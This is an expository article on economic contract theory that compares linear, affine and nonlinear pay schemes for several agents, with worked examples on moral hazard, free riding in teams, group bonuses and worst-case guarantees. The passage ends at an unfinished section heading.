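# Linear and Nonlinear Contracts for Several Agents: When Each Is Optimal

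## The contracting problem and what "linear" means with several agents

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can pay others, the agents, to act on her behalf. It matters most when she cannot watch them. A sales director sees the month's orders but not how hard each salesperson tried, so she has to base pay on the orders. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that the principal sees results but not the effort or action that produced them. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work in this field (Feldman, 2025, *Combinatorial Contract Design*). Holmström's 1982 paper on moral hazard in teams remains the usual starting point for problems with several agents.

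Firms respond with very different pay schemes. Some pay a commission on each sale, or give every partner a fixed share of the profit, so that pay rises in a straight line with results. Others pay a bonus only when the whole group succeeds, or hold a tournament and give a prize to whoever sells most. Economists have long asked which scheme is best for the principal, and they still give conflicting answers when there are several agents. Their answers are harder to compare because papers use "linear" for different schemes.

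### How the game runs

The standard model is a game in four steps.

1. The principal offers a contract, which lists a payment to each agent for every result that might occur.
2. Each agent privately chooses an action and bears its cost.
3. The actions together fix the probabilities of the possible results. One result occurs, and everyone sees it.
4. The principal collects the value of the result and makes the payments that the contract lists.

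*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives this order for a single agent, and it carries over to several. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) adds a step in which the agent may refuse the contract. An agent has no reason to refuse if he has a costless action and never has to pay the principal.

The technology is the set of actions available to the agents, along with the cost of each action and the probabilities of the results it leads to. Dai and Toikka (2017), in a draft of *Robust Incentives for Teams*, write the payoffs for a team of any size. If the result is y, agent i receives w_i(y), and his payoff is w_i(y) − c_i(a_i), where c_i(a_i) is the cost of his action a_i. The principal's payoff is v(y), the money value of the result, minus the sum of the payments. The result y may be a single number for the whole team or a list of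 individual outputs.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example with one agent. The result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. The agent can do nothing, which costs him nothing and always yields 0. He can take a moderate action at a cost of 1, which yields 1 or 7 with equal chances, or a strenuous action at a cost of 2, which yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. If a contract pays him 0, 1 and 3 for the three results, the moderate action earns him 2 on average, or 1 after its cost, and the strenuous action earns him 8/3, or 2/3 after its cost. He therefore takes the moderate action. The result is then worth 4 on average to the principal, who pays him 2 on average and keeps 2. If she sees a result of 1, she cannot tell which of the two costly actions he took.

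Only averages matter in this calculation because both parties are risk neutral, so the agent values a sure payment of 2 the same as an even chance of 4 or nothing. The model also imposes limited liability, meaning payments to agents can never be negative. Without this rule, the principal in the example could sell the agent the whole result for a fee of 4. He would take the strenuous action, whose average value of 6 just covers the fee and his cost, and she would earn 4, the largest surplus this technology allows. But if the result were 1, he would lose 3 before counting his effort, and few employees could accept such a deal. Dütting and colleagues say they assume limited liability partly to rule out trivial, unrealistic solutions. Limited liability is also what makes incentives costly in this family of models, while in other classic models the cost comes from agents' dislike of risk.

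With several agents, one agent's best action can depend on what the others do. The models therefore use Nash equilibrium, in which each agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and none gains by changing his own alone. A contract may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose each of two agents can work at a cost of 1/4 and succeed for certain, or shirk for free and fail for certain. Each success is worth 1 to the principal, and she pays each agent 1/2 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Both working is an equilibrium, since each agent nets 1/4 and would net 0 by shirking. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, since an agent who worked alone would bear the cost of 1/4 and earn nothing. The principal makes 1 if both work and 0 if both shirk.

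Economists usually value such a contract at 1, because they assume that the agents play whichever equilibrium the principal prefers. This assumption, called partial implementation, extends the single-agent rule that an indifferent agent chooses what the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues justify that rule by observing that a tiny change in payments would make the agent's preference strict. That argument fails in the example above, where no tiny change removes the bad equilibrium. Dai and Toikka adopt partial implementation because it stays closest to the standard model and ensures that an optimal contract exists. They report essentially the same results if the agents instead play the worst equilibrium for the principal, excluding any equilibrium that is worse for every agent than another one. In the example, that rule also selects the equilibrium in which both agents work. Kambhampati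 (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, considers a principal who puts some weight on the worst equilibrium and the rest on the best. Partial implementation is the case in which the worst has weight zero.

### Affine pay and a test for it

A contract is affine if pay equals a constant plus a fixed rate on each observed result, whether the agent's own or another's. With two agents whose results are y1 and y2, an affine contract gives agent 1

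pay = α0 + α1·y1 + α2·y2.

Zuo writes the same formula for any number of results and allows the constant and the rates to be positive or negative. A linear contract is an affine contract with no constant. A piece rate is a linear contract with only the own-output term, α1·y1.

Much of the argument requires only two agents who each succeed (1) or fail (0). A contract that treats them alike then consists of four wages, which Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, writes as w11, w10, w01 and w00. The first digit is the agent's own result and the second is his colleague's, so w10 is what an agent earns when he succeeds and his colleague fails.

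Putting the four cases into the affine formula gives w00 = α0, w10 = α0 + α1, w01 = α0 + α2 and w11 = α0 + α1 + α2. Both w11 + w00 and w10 + w01 then come to 2α0 + α1 + α2. A contract is therefore affine only if

w11 + w00 = w10 + w01.

Conversely, if the rates may be negative, any four wages that pass the test fit the formula. The condition can be rewritten as w11 − w01 = w10 − w00, which means that an agent's own success must add the same amount to his pay whether his colleague succeeds or fails.

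The size of the failure has a meaning as well. Let D stand for w11 + w00 − w10 − w01. Whatever the four wages are, agent 1's pay equals

w00 + (w10 − w00)·y1 + (w01 − w00)·y2 + D·y1·y2.

The last term affects pay only when both agents succeed. If D is zero, an agent's average pay depends on how often each of the two succeeds, not on whether their successes tend to coincide. If D is positive and the agents succeed independently, an agent gains more from effort when his colleague is more likely to succeed. This is why the joint bonus in the earlier example had a good and a bad equilibrium. A piece rate of 1/2 would have left each agent with 1/4 from working, whatever the other did.

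Contracts can be classified by whether they are affine, and also by how an agent's pay changes with a colleague's result. Kambhampati takes the second classification from Che and Yoo's *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (2001). Under independent performance evaluation, an agent's pay ignores the colleague's result, so w11 = w10 and w01 = w00. Under joint evaluation, his pay rises with it, so w11 ≥ w10 and w01 ≥ w00, with at least one inequality strict. Under relative evaluation, both inequalities are reversed. Some contracts fit none of the three, such as one in which a colleague's success raises the pay of an agent who succeeds and lowers the pay of an agent who fails.

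| Scheme | w11 | w10 | w01 | w00 | w11 + w00 | w10 + w01 | Affine? | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | independent |
| One quarter of total output | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | joint |
| Bonus of 1/2 for joint success | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | no | joint |
| Tournament, prize of 1/2 split on a tie | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | relative |
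| Prize of 1/2 for a sole winner only | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | no | relative |

The tournament that splits the prize is affine only because each result has two values. Its four wages are exactly 1/4 + (1/4)·(y1 − y2), a constant plus a positive rate on the agent's own result and an equal negative rate on his colleague's. Dai and Toikka define the same tournament for outputs on any finite grid. With more than two values, an agent can win the same prize by a wide or a narrow margin, so pay is no longer affine in the results. Kambhampati's definition of "affine" also requires every rate to be zero or positive, so in his papers even the two-valued version counts as nonaffine.

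When each result can only be a success or a failure, independent evaluation is always affine. With finer measures of output it may not be. A bonus for selling more than a hundred units, for example, ignores colleagues' results but is not affine. If the whole team produces one project that either succeeds or fails, every contract is affine, because two payments always lie on a straight line. Feldman can therefore restrict attention to linear contracts in such models without loss of generality. The shape of pay matters only when there are several results, or one result with more than two values.

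### Two uses of one word

Pay that depends on colleagues need not be nonlinear, as the second row of the table shows, although discussions of team pay often treat it as if it must be. Kambhampati describes a company, studied by Rees, Zax and Herries in 2003, in which 3,287 of 3,795 salespeople were paid partly on their group's sales, although they worked alone. The performance part of monthly income put a weight of 0.7 on a function of the person's own revenue relative to target and 0.3 on a function of the group's. Both functions were nonlinear and had jumps, so the scheme was not affine. If the company had used two straight lines with the same weights, each salesperson's pay would have been affine and would have depended on colleagues just as much.

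"Linear" is ambiguous with two agents. A contract can be linear in each agent's own output, which makes it a piece rate, or linear in their total output, which makes it a share of the total. With one agent the two are the same, since his own output is the total. As the total goes from 0 to 1 to 2 successes, the quarter share pays an agent 0, 1/4 and 1/2, which is a straight line. The joint bonus pays 0, 0 and 1/2, which is a line with a kink. Pay under the piece rate isn't a function of the total, because a total of 1 can mean pay of 1/2 or 0, depending on who succeeded.

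Dai and Toikka (2022) call a contract linear when each agent i receives a fixed fraction α_i of the total value v(y), where the fractions may differ between agents. In the published paper, they interpret such a contract as profit-sharing or equity. Fixed shares also give the agents a common interest in the total, a property they generalise as interest alignment. In the four-wage notation, their linear contract is the affine case with no constant and equal rates on both results, so a piece rate is affine but not linear in their sense. An early draft of Kambhampati's *Robust Performance Evaluation* (2020) also used "linear" for a constant share of team output, so "nonlinear" there could cover a piece rate. His 2024 draft removes the ambiguity by defining "affine" explicitly. The calibrated contracts he studies in that draft replace part of a piece rate with a bonus for joint success, and they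 miss the affine condition by exactly the size of the bonus.

### Expected profit and the guarantee

Whether a contract is optimal depends on the criterion used to judge it. If the principal knows the technology, the natural criterion is expected profit, which is the average value of the results minus the average payments in the equilibrium the agents will play. A principal who is unsure of the technology but can assign probabilities to the possibilities can use the same criterion. Economists call this approach Bayesian. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) contrasts the finely tuned contracts that this approach prescribes with the simple linear schemes that often prevail in practice.

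In the worst-case models, the principal knows some of the agents' actions, called the known actions, and allows that they may have others. She cannot attach probabilities to these possibilities, so she ranks each contract by its guarantee, her lowest expected profit from it over every case she considers possible. In Dai and Toikka's notation, where A0 is the known technology and V(w, A) is the expected profit from contract w under technology A, the guarantee V(w) is the infimum of V(w, A) over all A that contain A0. The principal is pessimistic about what the agents can do but optimistic about how they will coordinate, because V(w, A) assumes her preferred equilibrium.

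The same contract can score very differently on the two yardsticks. In the earlier example, a single agent was paid 0, 1 and 3 for results worth 0, 1 and 7, and the expected profit was 2. Suppose he also has a costless action, unknown to the principal, that yields 7 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise. It earns him 1.02, slightly more than the 1 he nets from the moderate action, so he switches. The principal makes nothing on a result of 1 and 4 on a result of 7, so her expected profit is 0.04. If the 7 is even rarer, her expected profit can be arbitrarily close to zero. It cannot be negative, because no payment exceeds the value of the result, so the contract's guarantee is 0.

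Dai and Toikka give a practical reason to care about the lower figure. A large airline has many cabin crews whose members change often and who face different aircraft, passengers and delays. Each crew knows its own circumstances, but the airline cannot easily write them all into a contract, so it may want one scheme that works tolerably well for every crew.

The guarantee's demands depend on which cases the principal considers possible. Dai and Toikka let one agent's unknown actions affect another's output, whereas Kambhampati's principal is sure that they cannot. Zuo's principal knows every action and its average result, and is unsure only of how results spread around that average.

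## When affine pay is optimal and the principal knows the technology

### From two results to four

When a team produces a single result with only two values, every contract is affine, but its constant can still matter. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) give an example in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* with one agent, who can do nothing and produce 1, or bear a cost of 4/3 and produce 3. The cheapest way to make him work is to pay 4/3 for a result of 3 and nothing for a result of 1, which leaves the principal 5/3. This pay equals −2/3 plus 2/3 of the result. A linear contract has no constant, so it also pays the agent for the 1 he would have produced anyway. To make him work, the principal would have to give him two thirds of the whole result, which would leave her 1, the same as if she paid him nothing.

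This gap disappears when failure is worth 0. Limited liability rules out a negative payment for failure, and a positive one would only weaken the incentive to succeed, so the principal pays nothing for failure and a share for success. Klimm, Lippke and Warode (2026), in *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids*, prove that a single share is still enough when the agent chooses effort on a continuous scale and divides it among several activities.

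With two agents who each succeed or fail, an affine contract sets an agent's four possible wages with only three numbers, so it may be unable to produce the best combination. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be easy or hard, and both agents face the same conditions, which the principal cannot see. In easy conditions, an agent succeeds whether or not he works. In hard conditions, an agent who works succeeds half the time, independently of his colleague, and an agent who shirks fails. Work costs an agent 1/16.

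An agent who works raises his chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4. Under an affine contract, his success adds the same amount to his pay whatever his colleague does, so that amount must be at least 1/4 to make him work. The principal then pays him at least 3/16 on average for effort that costs him 1/16. She could instead pay him 1/2 if he succeeds while his colleague fails, and nothing otherwise. When both work, this happens one time in eight, so his average pay is 1/16, which just covers his cost. If he shirks while his colleague works, he is paid nothing, because he succeeds only in easy conditions, when his colleague succeeds too. The affine contract costs three times as much because it also rewards success in easy conditions, which does not depend on effort.

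### Mirrlees's penalty

The same logic applies when results take many values and the agent dislikes risk. Holmström (2016) explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the best contract in the standard model makes pay depend on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is if the agent works than if he shirks. The shape of that ratio depends on the noise in the results, so the best contract can have almost any shape and can even pay less for a better result.

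In the mid-1970s the economist James Mirrlees studied a case in which the agent chooses his effort once and output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. The principal's ideal, which economists call the first best, is that the agent works as hard as is efficient and receives a fixed wage, so that he bears no risk. Mirrlees showed that the principal can come as close to this as she likes with a fixed wage and a rare, harsh penalty.

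For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, working raises average output from 0 to 1, and the principal penalises the agent if output falls below −2. Output falls that low 0.13% of the time if the agent works and 2.3% of the time if he shirks, about 17 times as often. To deter shirking, the penalty must lower the agent's utility about 47 times as much as effort does. But an agent who works rarely suffers the penalty, so it lowers his expected utility by only 6% as much as effort does. If the principal lowers the cutoff to −4, a shirker is 110 times as likely as a worker to fall below it. The penalty must then lower utility about 32,000 times as much as effort does, but it lowers a worker's expected utility by less than 1% as much.

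The principal can always improve on such a scheme by lowering the cutoff further, so no contract is optimal. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, attributes the result to the tails of the normal distribution, where an outcome is very informative about what the agent did. The scheme also needs unlimited punishments, which limited liability forbids. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) notes that the scheme can also be ruled out by assuming finitely many results, each with positive probability whatever the agent does.

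### Effort spread over time

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom questioned a different premise, that the agent chooses his effort only once. A salesperson can see how his month is going. If on the 28th he is far short of his bonus target, or has already passed it, he may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month. Mirrlees's penalty has a similar weakness, because an agent who can watch his total could shirk while it is comfortably high and work only when it nears the cutoff. Under a constant commission, one more sale earns the salesperson the same amount on any day.

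Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, turned this observation into a theorem. The simplest form of the argument has five steps.

1. The month consists of many short periods. In each one the agent sells one unit or none, and effort makes a sale more likely. He knows the whole history when he chooses his effort. The principal pays him at the end and may use the full record.
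2. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion. If he receives m and his effort costs him k, his utility is 1 − exp[−r(m − k)], where r measures his dislike of risk. With this utility, the money he has already earned does not affect how he views the next gamble.
3. The past therefore changes neither his preferences nor his opportunities, and the principal faces the same problem in every period. Each period has two possible results, so her solution is two payments, a base amount and a bonus for a sale.
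4. Over the month, pay adds up to a constant plus the bonus times the number of sales. The dates of the sales do not matter.
5. As the periods get shorter, the running total approaches a Brownian motion, a path that moves at some average rate, called its drift, while small random shocks push it up and down. The agent's effort sets the drift. The best contract is a constant plus a fixed rate on the final total, and the agent keeps his effort constant throughout.

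Holmström and Milgrom call this contract linear, although its constant makes it affine. Pay follows a straight line because each period in step 3 has only two possible results, so the principal chooses only two payments. If a period can also bring a large order, the principal sets a separate payment for each kind of event. Pay is then linear in the numbers of small and large orders, but the bonus for a large order need not be proportional to its value. In the Brownian version, pay is linear in revenue if the principal can observe only revenue.

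Because effort is constant, the final total is normally distributed around it, just as in Mirrlees's model. Holmström and Milgrom have in effect shown that the principal can use that simple model as long as she considers only affine contracts. The best rate then follows from a short calculation. Let output y have mean e and variance s², let effort e cost ce²/2, and let pay be a constant plus b·y. The agent values his risky pay at its average minus rb²s²/2, and he chooses e = b/c. The principal can use the constant to divide the gains, so she picks the rate that maximises the total surplus, e − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2. The answer is

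b = 1/(1 + r c s²).

If r, c and s² all equal 1, the rate is 0.50 and the surplus is 0.25, against 0.50 in the first best.

The formula implies lower rates where results are noisier. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the evidence mixed, partly because people who mind risk less choose riskier work. Ackerberg and Botticini's 2002 study of farm contracts in Renaissance Italy supports the prediction once it accounts for that sorting.

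### What each premise does

The result needs several assumptions at once, which Edmans and Gabaix list in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*: exponential utility, an effort cost measured in money, normally distributed noise and continuous time.

Step 2 relies on exponential utility. With other preferences, an agent who has had a good start may become more or less willing to bear risk, and the principal would want to adjust his incentives in response. Hemmer (2017), in *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, identifies other preferences that keep most of the model's simplicity but add a convex part to the linear contract. The monetary cost of effort matters for the same reason. An agent's utility depends on his pay minus this cost, so a higher income does not make effort feel more or less costly.

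Mirrlees's scheme fails when the agent can respond to his own progress. In the basic model he chooses one number while the principal chooses a payment for every possible result, so she can fine-tune the contract. Once he can adjust as he goes, he can produce almost any distribution of final totals, and a complicated contract gives him more to exploit.

*Gaussian Agency problems with memory and Linear Contracts* (2022) proves that linear contracts remain optimal for a single output even when its random shocks are not independent over time.

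What the agent controls matters more. In the original model he sets the drift but not the size of the shocks. Jaeyoung Sung showed in 1995 that pay stays linear in the final result if the agent can also choose the variance and the principal sees only that result. *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management* (2014) considers a principal who can watch output as it moves, while the agent chooses his exposure to several sources of risk. The best contract is then linear in both output and its quadratic variation, the sum of its squared small movements, which measures how much output has fluctuated. In numerical examples, a principal who leaves out such terms can lose a significant amount.

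The model also has no limited liability. Normal output can fall to any level, so an agent whose pay rises with output must sometimes pay the principal. If he cannot, the best contract may not be a straight line. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) describes a result by Opp for exponentially distributed output and an agent who chooses effort once. With limited liability, the best contract is a straight line if the principal wants low effort and has a kink if she wants high effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes a related criticism, that the 1987 model does not explain why so many contracts include a pay floor.

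### Several agents

Koo, Shim and Sung showed in 2008 that linear contracts remain optimal for a team in which each agent has his own output and cannot observe the others, so the agents cannot make deals about effort. Each agent takes the others' choices as given, which keeps the contracting problem the same at every moment. His optimal contract is linear in all the outputs, including those of his colleagues.

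Agents who can observe one another may agree to work less, or insure each other against bad luck. Barlo and Özdoğan (2011), in *Optimality of Linearity with Collusion and Renegotiation*, allow for both. Their N agents jointly control the mean and variance of a single team output, and they can sign enforceable side contracts and renegotiate them at any moment. Because all have exponential utility, they behave like one agent whose risk aversion is

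R = 1/(1/r1 + 1/r2 + … + 1/rN),

which is lower than that of any member. The principal can treat the team as a single agent and offer it a linear contract. Agent i then receives the fraction R/ri of the team's pay. If r1 = 1 and r2 = 3, R is 3/4, so the first agent gets three quarters of the pay and the second gets one quarter. This division already shares the risk efficiently, so the agents have nothing to gain by trading among themselves.

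Linear pay does not always have this protection. Barlo and Özdoğan (2012), in *Team Beats Collusion*, give an example with two equally risk-averse agents. The first can raise average output from 5 to 10, and the second can cut its variance from 2 to 1. The best contract that ignores side deals gives each agent 20% of output plus a fixed sum, and is meant to get only the first to work hard. To reduce his risk, the first agent pays the second 0.195 to work hard too, and both are better off. The principal loses nothing here, but such deals can cost her money in other cases. Barlo and Özdoğan prove that, among linear contracts that survive side deals, she does best by hiring the agents as a team and letting them coordinate.

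*Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren, 2026) drops risk aversion and lets one agent's output affect another's. An interaction function gives the strength of each agent's effect on every other. The paper derives an explicit optimal contract that is linear in the paths of the outputs, but its rates change over time.

Suppose two agents work for one unit of time, and each unit of the first agent's accumulated output raises the second agent's output by one unit per unit of time. The second agent does not affect the first. An extra unit that the first agent produces at time t adds 1 to his own final output and 1 − t to the second agent's, so the optimal contract pays him at a rate of 2 − t. The second agent's rate is always 1, but the contract subtracts from his pay whatever the first agent contributed to his output. Because the first agent's earlier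 output affects the second agent for longer, the principal's problem changes over time, and a constant rate on final output would give the first agent the wrong incentives. Other contracts are also optimal here, because the agents are risk-neutral and the principal can add terms that change only their risk.

### Noise that agents share

When agents are risk-averse, a colleague's output is useful for setting an agent's pay even if the agents do not affect each other. For example, two salespeople in one region both sell less when demand there is weak. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) sets out the standard contract for this case, which pays agent 1 a constant plus b·y1 + d·y2, where y1 is agent 1's output and y2 is the colleague's.

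Let each output have noise of variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the two. Agent 1 cannot influence y2, so the rate d has no effect on his effort, which is still b/c. It does affect his risk, because the variance of his pay is

s²(b² + d² + 2ρbd).

For any given b, this is smallest at d = −ρb, where it equals s²b²(1 − ρ²). The rest of the calculation is the same as for one agent, with s²(1 − ρ²) in place of s², so the best rate on his own output is

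b = 1/(1 + r c s²(1 − ρ²)).

With r = c = s² = 1 and no correlation, b is 0.50 and d is 0, so pay is a salary plus a piece rate. A correlation of 0.8 raises b to about 0.74, lowers d to about −0.59, and raises the surplus from each agent from 0.25 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.3 raises b only to 0.52. If the correlation is negative, d is positive and a colleague's success raises pay.

The principal uses the negative rate to remove the agents' shared luck from their pay, not to make them compete. She can then reward effort more strongly at the same risk. This is relative performance evaluation, but the contract is still affine, unlike most tournaments.

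Side deals are a bigger danger here. Barlo and Özdoğan summarise a 1990 paper in which Holmström and Milgrom compare agents who can trade with each other and agents who cannot. Trading helps the principal when each agent's production is separate and the correlation between their noise is low enough. The result suggests that trading may hurt her when the correlation is strong, which is when comparing the agents is most valuable.

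### Ability that only the agent knows

So far the principal has known how costly effort is for each agent. In practice she may not know who is talented, which economists call adverse selection. McAfee and McMillan (1991), in *Optimal Contracts for Teams*, study teams in which each member alone knows his ability and nobody can observe effort. They find that, under certain conditions, the optimal contracts are linear in the team's output.

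When only the agents know their own ability, the principal can offer a menu of linear contracts and let each agent choose. Agents who expect to produce a lot choose a high rate and a small fixed sum, and the others prefer more fixed pay. Packham (2018), in *Optimal contracts under competition when uncertainty from adverse selection and moral hazard are present*, shows that in the Brownian model with a single agent, linear contracts remain optimal even if several principals compete for the agent.

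McAfee and McMillan also find that the outcome is the same whether the principal sees each member's contribution or only the total. For example, if a risk-neutral agent's output adds to that of his colleagues and his rate is 0.7, an extra unit earns him 0.7 whether the rate applies to his own output or to the total. Paying on the total also rewards him for his colleagues' work, but the principal can reduce his fixed pay to compensate. The equivalence would fail under limited liability if the fixed pay had to become negative. It would also fail for a risk-averse agent, who would have to bear the noise in everyone else's output.

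McAfee and McMillan conclude that a firm does not need to monitor individuals to stop them shirking, and that monitoring serves to discipline the monitor. The reason may be that paying agents shares of total output could tempt the principal to sabotage it. If two agents each receive 0.7 of the total, she pays out 1.4 for every unit the team produces, so she would gain if output fell. If she observes individual output and pays each agent 0.7 of his own, she keeps 0.3 of every unit and gains when output rises.

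### How much a linear contract can lose

Outside these models, linear pay is usually not optimal for a principal who knows the technology, but the loss may be small. In the earlier example with one agent and results worth 0, 1 and 7, Dütting and colleagues report that no linear contract earns the principal more than 3. A share of 1/4 induces the moderate action and a share of 1/2 the strenuous one, and she keeps 3 in both cases. The best contract pays 3 for a result of 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then takes the strenuous action, which produces 6 on average, and his average pay is 2.5, so she keeps 3.5. The linear contract wastes money by paying for a result of 1, which is three times as likely after the moderate action as after the strenuous one. Adding a constant would not help, since limited liability prevents her from making it negative.

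The loss can be much larger. Dütting and colleagues (2018) prove that with n actions the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. The worst cases use actions whose average results grow very fast while their costs grow almost as fast. Suppose three actions produce 1, 10 and 100 on average and cost 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The surplus, or average result minus cost, rises slowly from 1 to 1.9 to 2.8. A linear contract must give the agent 90% of the result to induce the second action and 99% to induce the third, and either way the principal keeps 1. If the results are informative enough about the action, a nonlinear contract can earn her nearly the whole 2.8. More extreme versions of the example bring the ratio as close to 3 as one likes.

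Dütting and colleagues also show that if the highest average result is H times the lowest, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of H, and that the same holds for the range of costs. A linear contract can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both results and costs vary enormously. Few standard applications have all three features. Even with only three possible results, however, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

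Much of the worst-case loss from linear pay remains even if the principal can use any contract that never pays the agent less for a better result. Dütting and colleagues show that the best contract overall can still earn her n − 1 times as much as the best contract of this kind. To capture the rest, she must sometimes pay the agent less for a better result, which gives a salesperson a reason to hide or cancel orders.

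## Shared output: profit shares against group bonuses

In McAfee and McMillan's model, the principal can promise her agents a combined payment for each extra unit of output that exceeds the unit's value. Partners who own a business together cannot do this, because their payments must always add up to exactly the value they produce, a condition economists call budget balance. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that in the standard case, no way of dividing the output gives partners the right incentives when they see only their total output and not anyone's effort.

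### Why partners free ride

Suppose two agents choose efforts e1 and e2, output is e1 + e2, and effort e costs an agent e²/2. The surplus is largest when each effort is 1. Output is then 2, the efforts cost 1/2 each, and the surplus is 1. If the agents split the output equally, each bears the whole cost of working harder but receives only half of what he adds, so he chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 3/4.

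Other sharing rules have the same problem. An agent's marginal share is the part of one more unit of output that he receives, and he works until the cost of producing one more unit equals that share. At an effort of 1 this cost is 1, so each agent needs a marginal share of 1, for a total of 2. But if payments always add up to output, the marginal shares add up to 1.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument covers only smooth rules. Partners might prefer a rule under which pay drops suddenly when output falls below 2, so he gives a proof that covers those rules too. Suppose output is 1.9. Either agent could have caused the shortfall by cutting his effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves him 0.095. Since nobody can tell who did it, a rule that deters both must cut each agent's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in all. But output has fallen by only 0.1, and under budget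 balance total pay cannot fall by more than output does.

The problem gets worse as the team grows. Ten equal partners each choose an effort of 1/10 and produce a surplus of 0.95, compared with a possible 5. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones if the principal sees only joint output, and that US survey data on workers fit this pattern.

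鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the debate that followed Holmstrom's paper, describes a group bonus that the chemical company Du Pont introduced in its fibres division in 1988. A marketing specialist there said she would look for savings in her advertising budget. If she saved $10,000 and half of it went into a bonus pool for the division's 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents.

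### Breaking the budget

Holmstrom's remedy gives up budget balance. Suppose each agent receives 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If his colleague's effort is 1, an agent who also chooses 1 earns the bonus and keeps 1/2 after his cost, while any lower effort earns him nothing. Both agents therefore work efficiently, and together they keep the whole output. Economists call this kind of group bonus a forcing contract.

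The scheme needs an outsider who takes the output when it falls short. As 鵜野 explains, the partners cannot enforce the penalty themselves. Once they have produced 1.9, none of them wants to throw it away, so they will split it. Each partner can foresee this, so the free riding returns. Holmstrom concludes that the principal has a role even if she never supervises anyone, because she can run schemes that do not balance the budget. He suggests this gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships.

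In the course notes *Moral hazard*, the outsider is a lender. The firm takes on a debt, and if it cannot pay both the debt and the bonuses, the lender collects the entire output. An ordinary loan would not work, because the lender could claim no more than the debt and the agents would share the rest.

The same outcome is possible without a sudden jump in pay. If each agent instead receives total output minus 1, the rule is affine with a marginal share of 1, so each chooses an effort of 1 whatever the other does. Output is 2 and each agent receives 1, just as under the bonus. Under both schemes, total pay falls by more than output when an agent reduces effort.

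The affine rule, however, requires more money from the agents and the outsider than the group bonus does. If output is 0, each agent must pay 1. If output is 3, the agents are owed 4, and the outsider must pay the remaining 1. In practice, each agent could pay 1 in advance and then receive the full output. 鵜野 notes that agents without enough money cannot post such a bond. Under the group bonus, agents never have to pay, and the total bonus never exceeds the team's output.

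### What a profit-taking principal can keep

Limited liability therefore separates the two schemes. Suppose a principal owns the output, cannot charge the agents anything, and wants the largest profit for herself. If she gives each agent a share α of the total, each chooses an effort of α, output is 2α, and she keeps

2α(1 − 2α).

The principal's best profit share is α = 1/4 for each agent, which earns her 1/4. Under limited liability, adding a constant payment does not help. A group bonus that pays each agent 1/2 if output reaches 2 just covers the agents' costs and leaves her 1, the whole surplus.

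The profit gap between linear pay and a group bonus widens as the team grows. With any number of agents, output under linear pay equals the sum of the shares the principal gives away. If that sum is s, her profit is s(1 − s), which is at most 1/4. Hiring more agents doesn't raise this maximum, because a new agent's share must come out of her own or a colleague's. Under a group bonus her profit is 1/2 per agent, so with ten agents it is 5.

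Team members differ, and one person's effort can make another's more useful. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, study how a principal should divide pay in such a team when the outcome is random and pay cannot be negative. At the best contract, the money needed to raise an agent's utility by one unit is proportional to the product of his productivity and his centrality, for every agent who is paid. This amount grows with his pay if he is risk-averse. Productivity is the extra output from a little more effort on his part. Centrality is how much output rises in response to a small extra incentive for him, once his colleagues have adjusted their own efforts. The same condition holds whether the principal pays bonuses for particular outcomes or gives each agent a constant share of revenue. If the agents are nearly risk-neutral, those with higher productivity must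 have lower centrality at the best contract.

### Luck

When the technology is known and output has no random part, the group bonus does much better than profit shares. If output is instead e1 + e2 plus a random amount that averages zero, profit shares work as before because the agents are risk-neutral.

The bonus is more sensitive to luck. Suppose each agent gets the bonus of 1 if output reaches 2, and luck is equally likely to add any amount between −1/2 and 1/2 to output. Efforts of 1 are still an equilibrium, but the team now reaches the target only half the time. Each agent's average pay is 1/2, which equals his cost, so he would do just as well by not working. If luck ranges from −1 to 1, extra effort raises the chance of a bonus only half as fast, and the only equilibrium is that nobody works.

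The principal can repair the scheme if she knows the range of luck. In the last case, she can offer each agent 2 if output reaches 2.5. When both work, this happens one time in four, so average pay is again 1/2 each and her average profit is 1. But whenever she pays the bonuses, she pays out 4 in total although the team has produced at most 3. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, criticises optimal contracts because they can require a very large payment with a very small probability, so a principal who has the probabilities slightly wrong may pay far too much or fail to motivate anyone.

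### What each agent expects of the other

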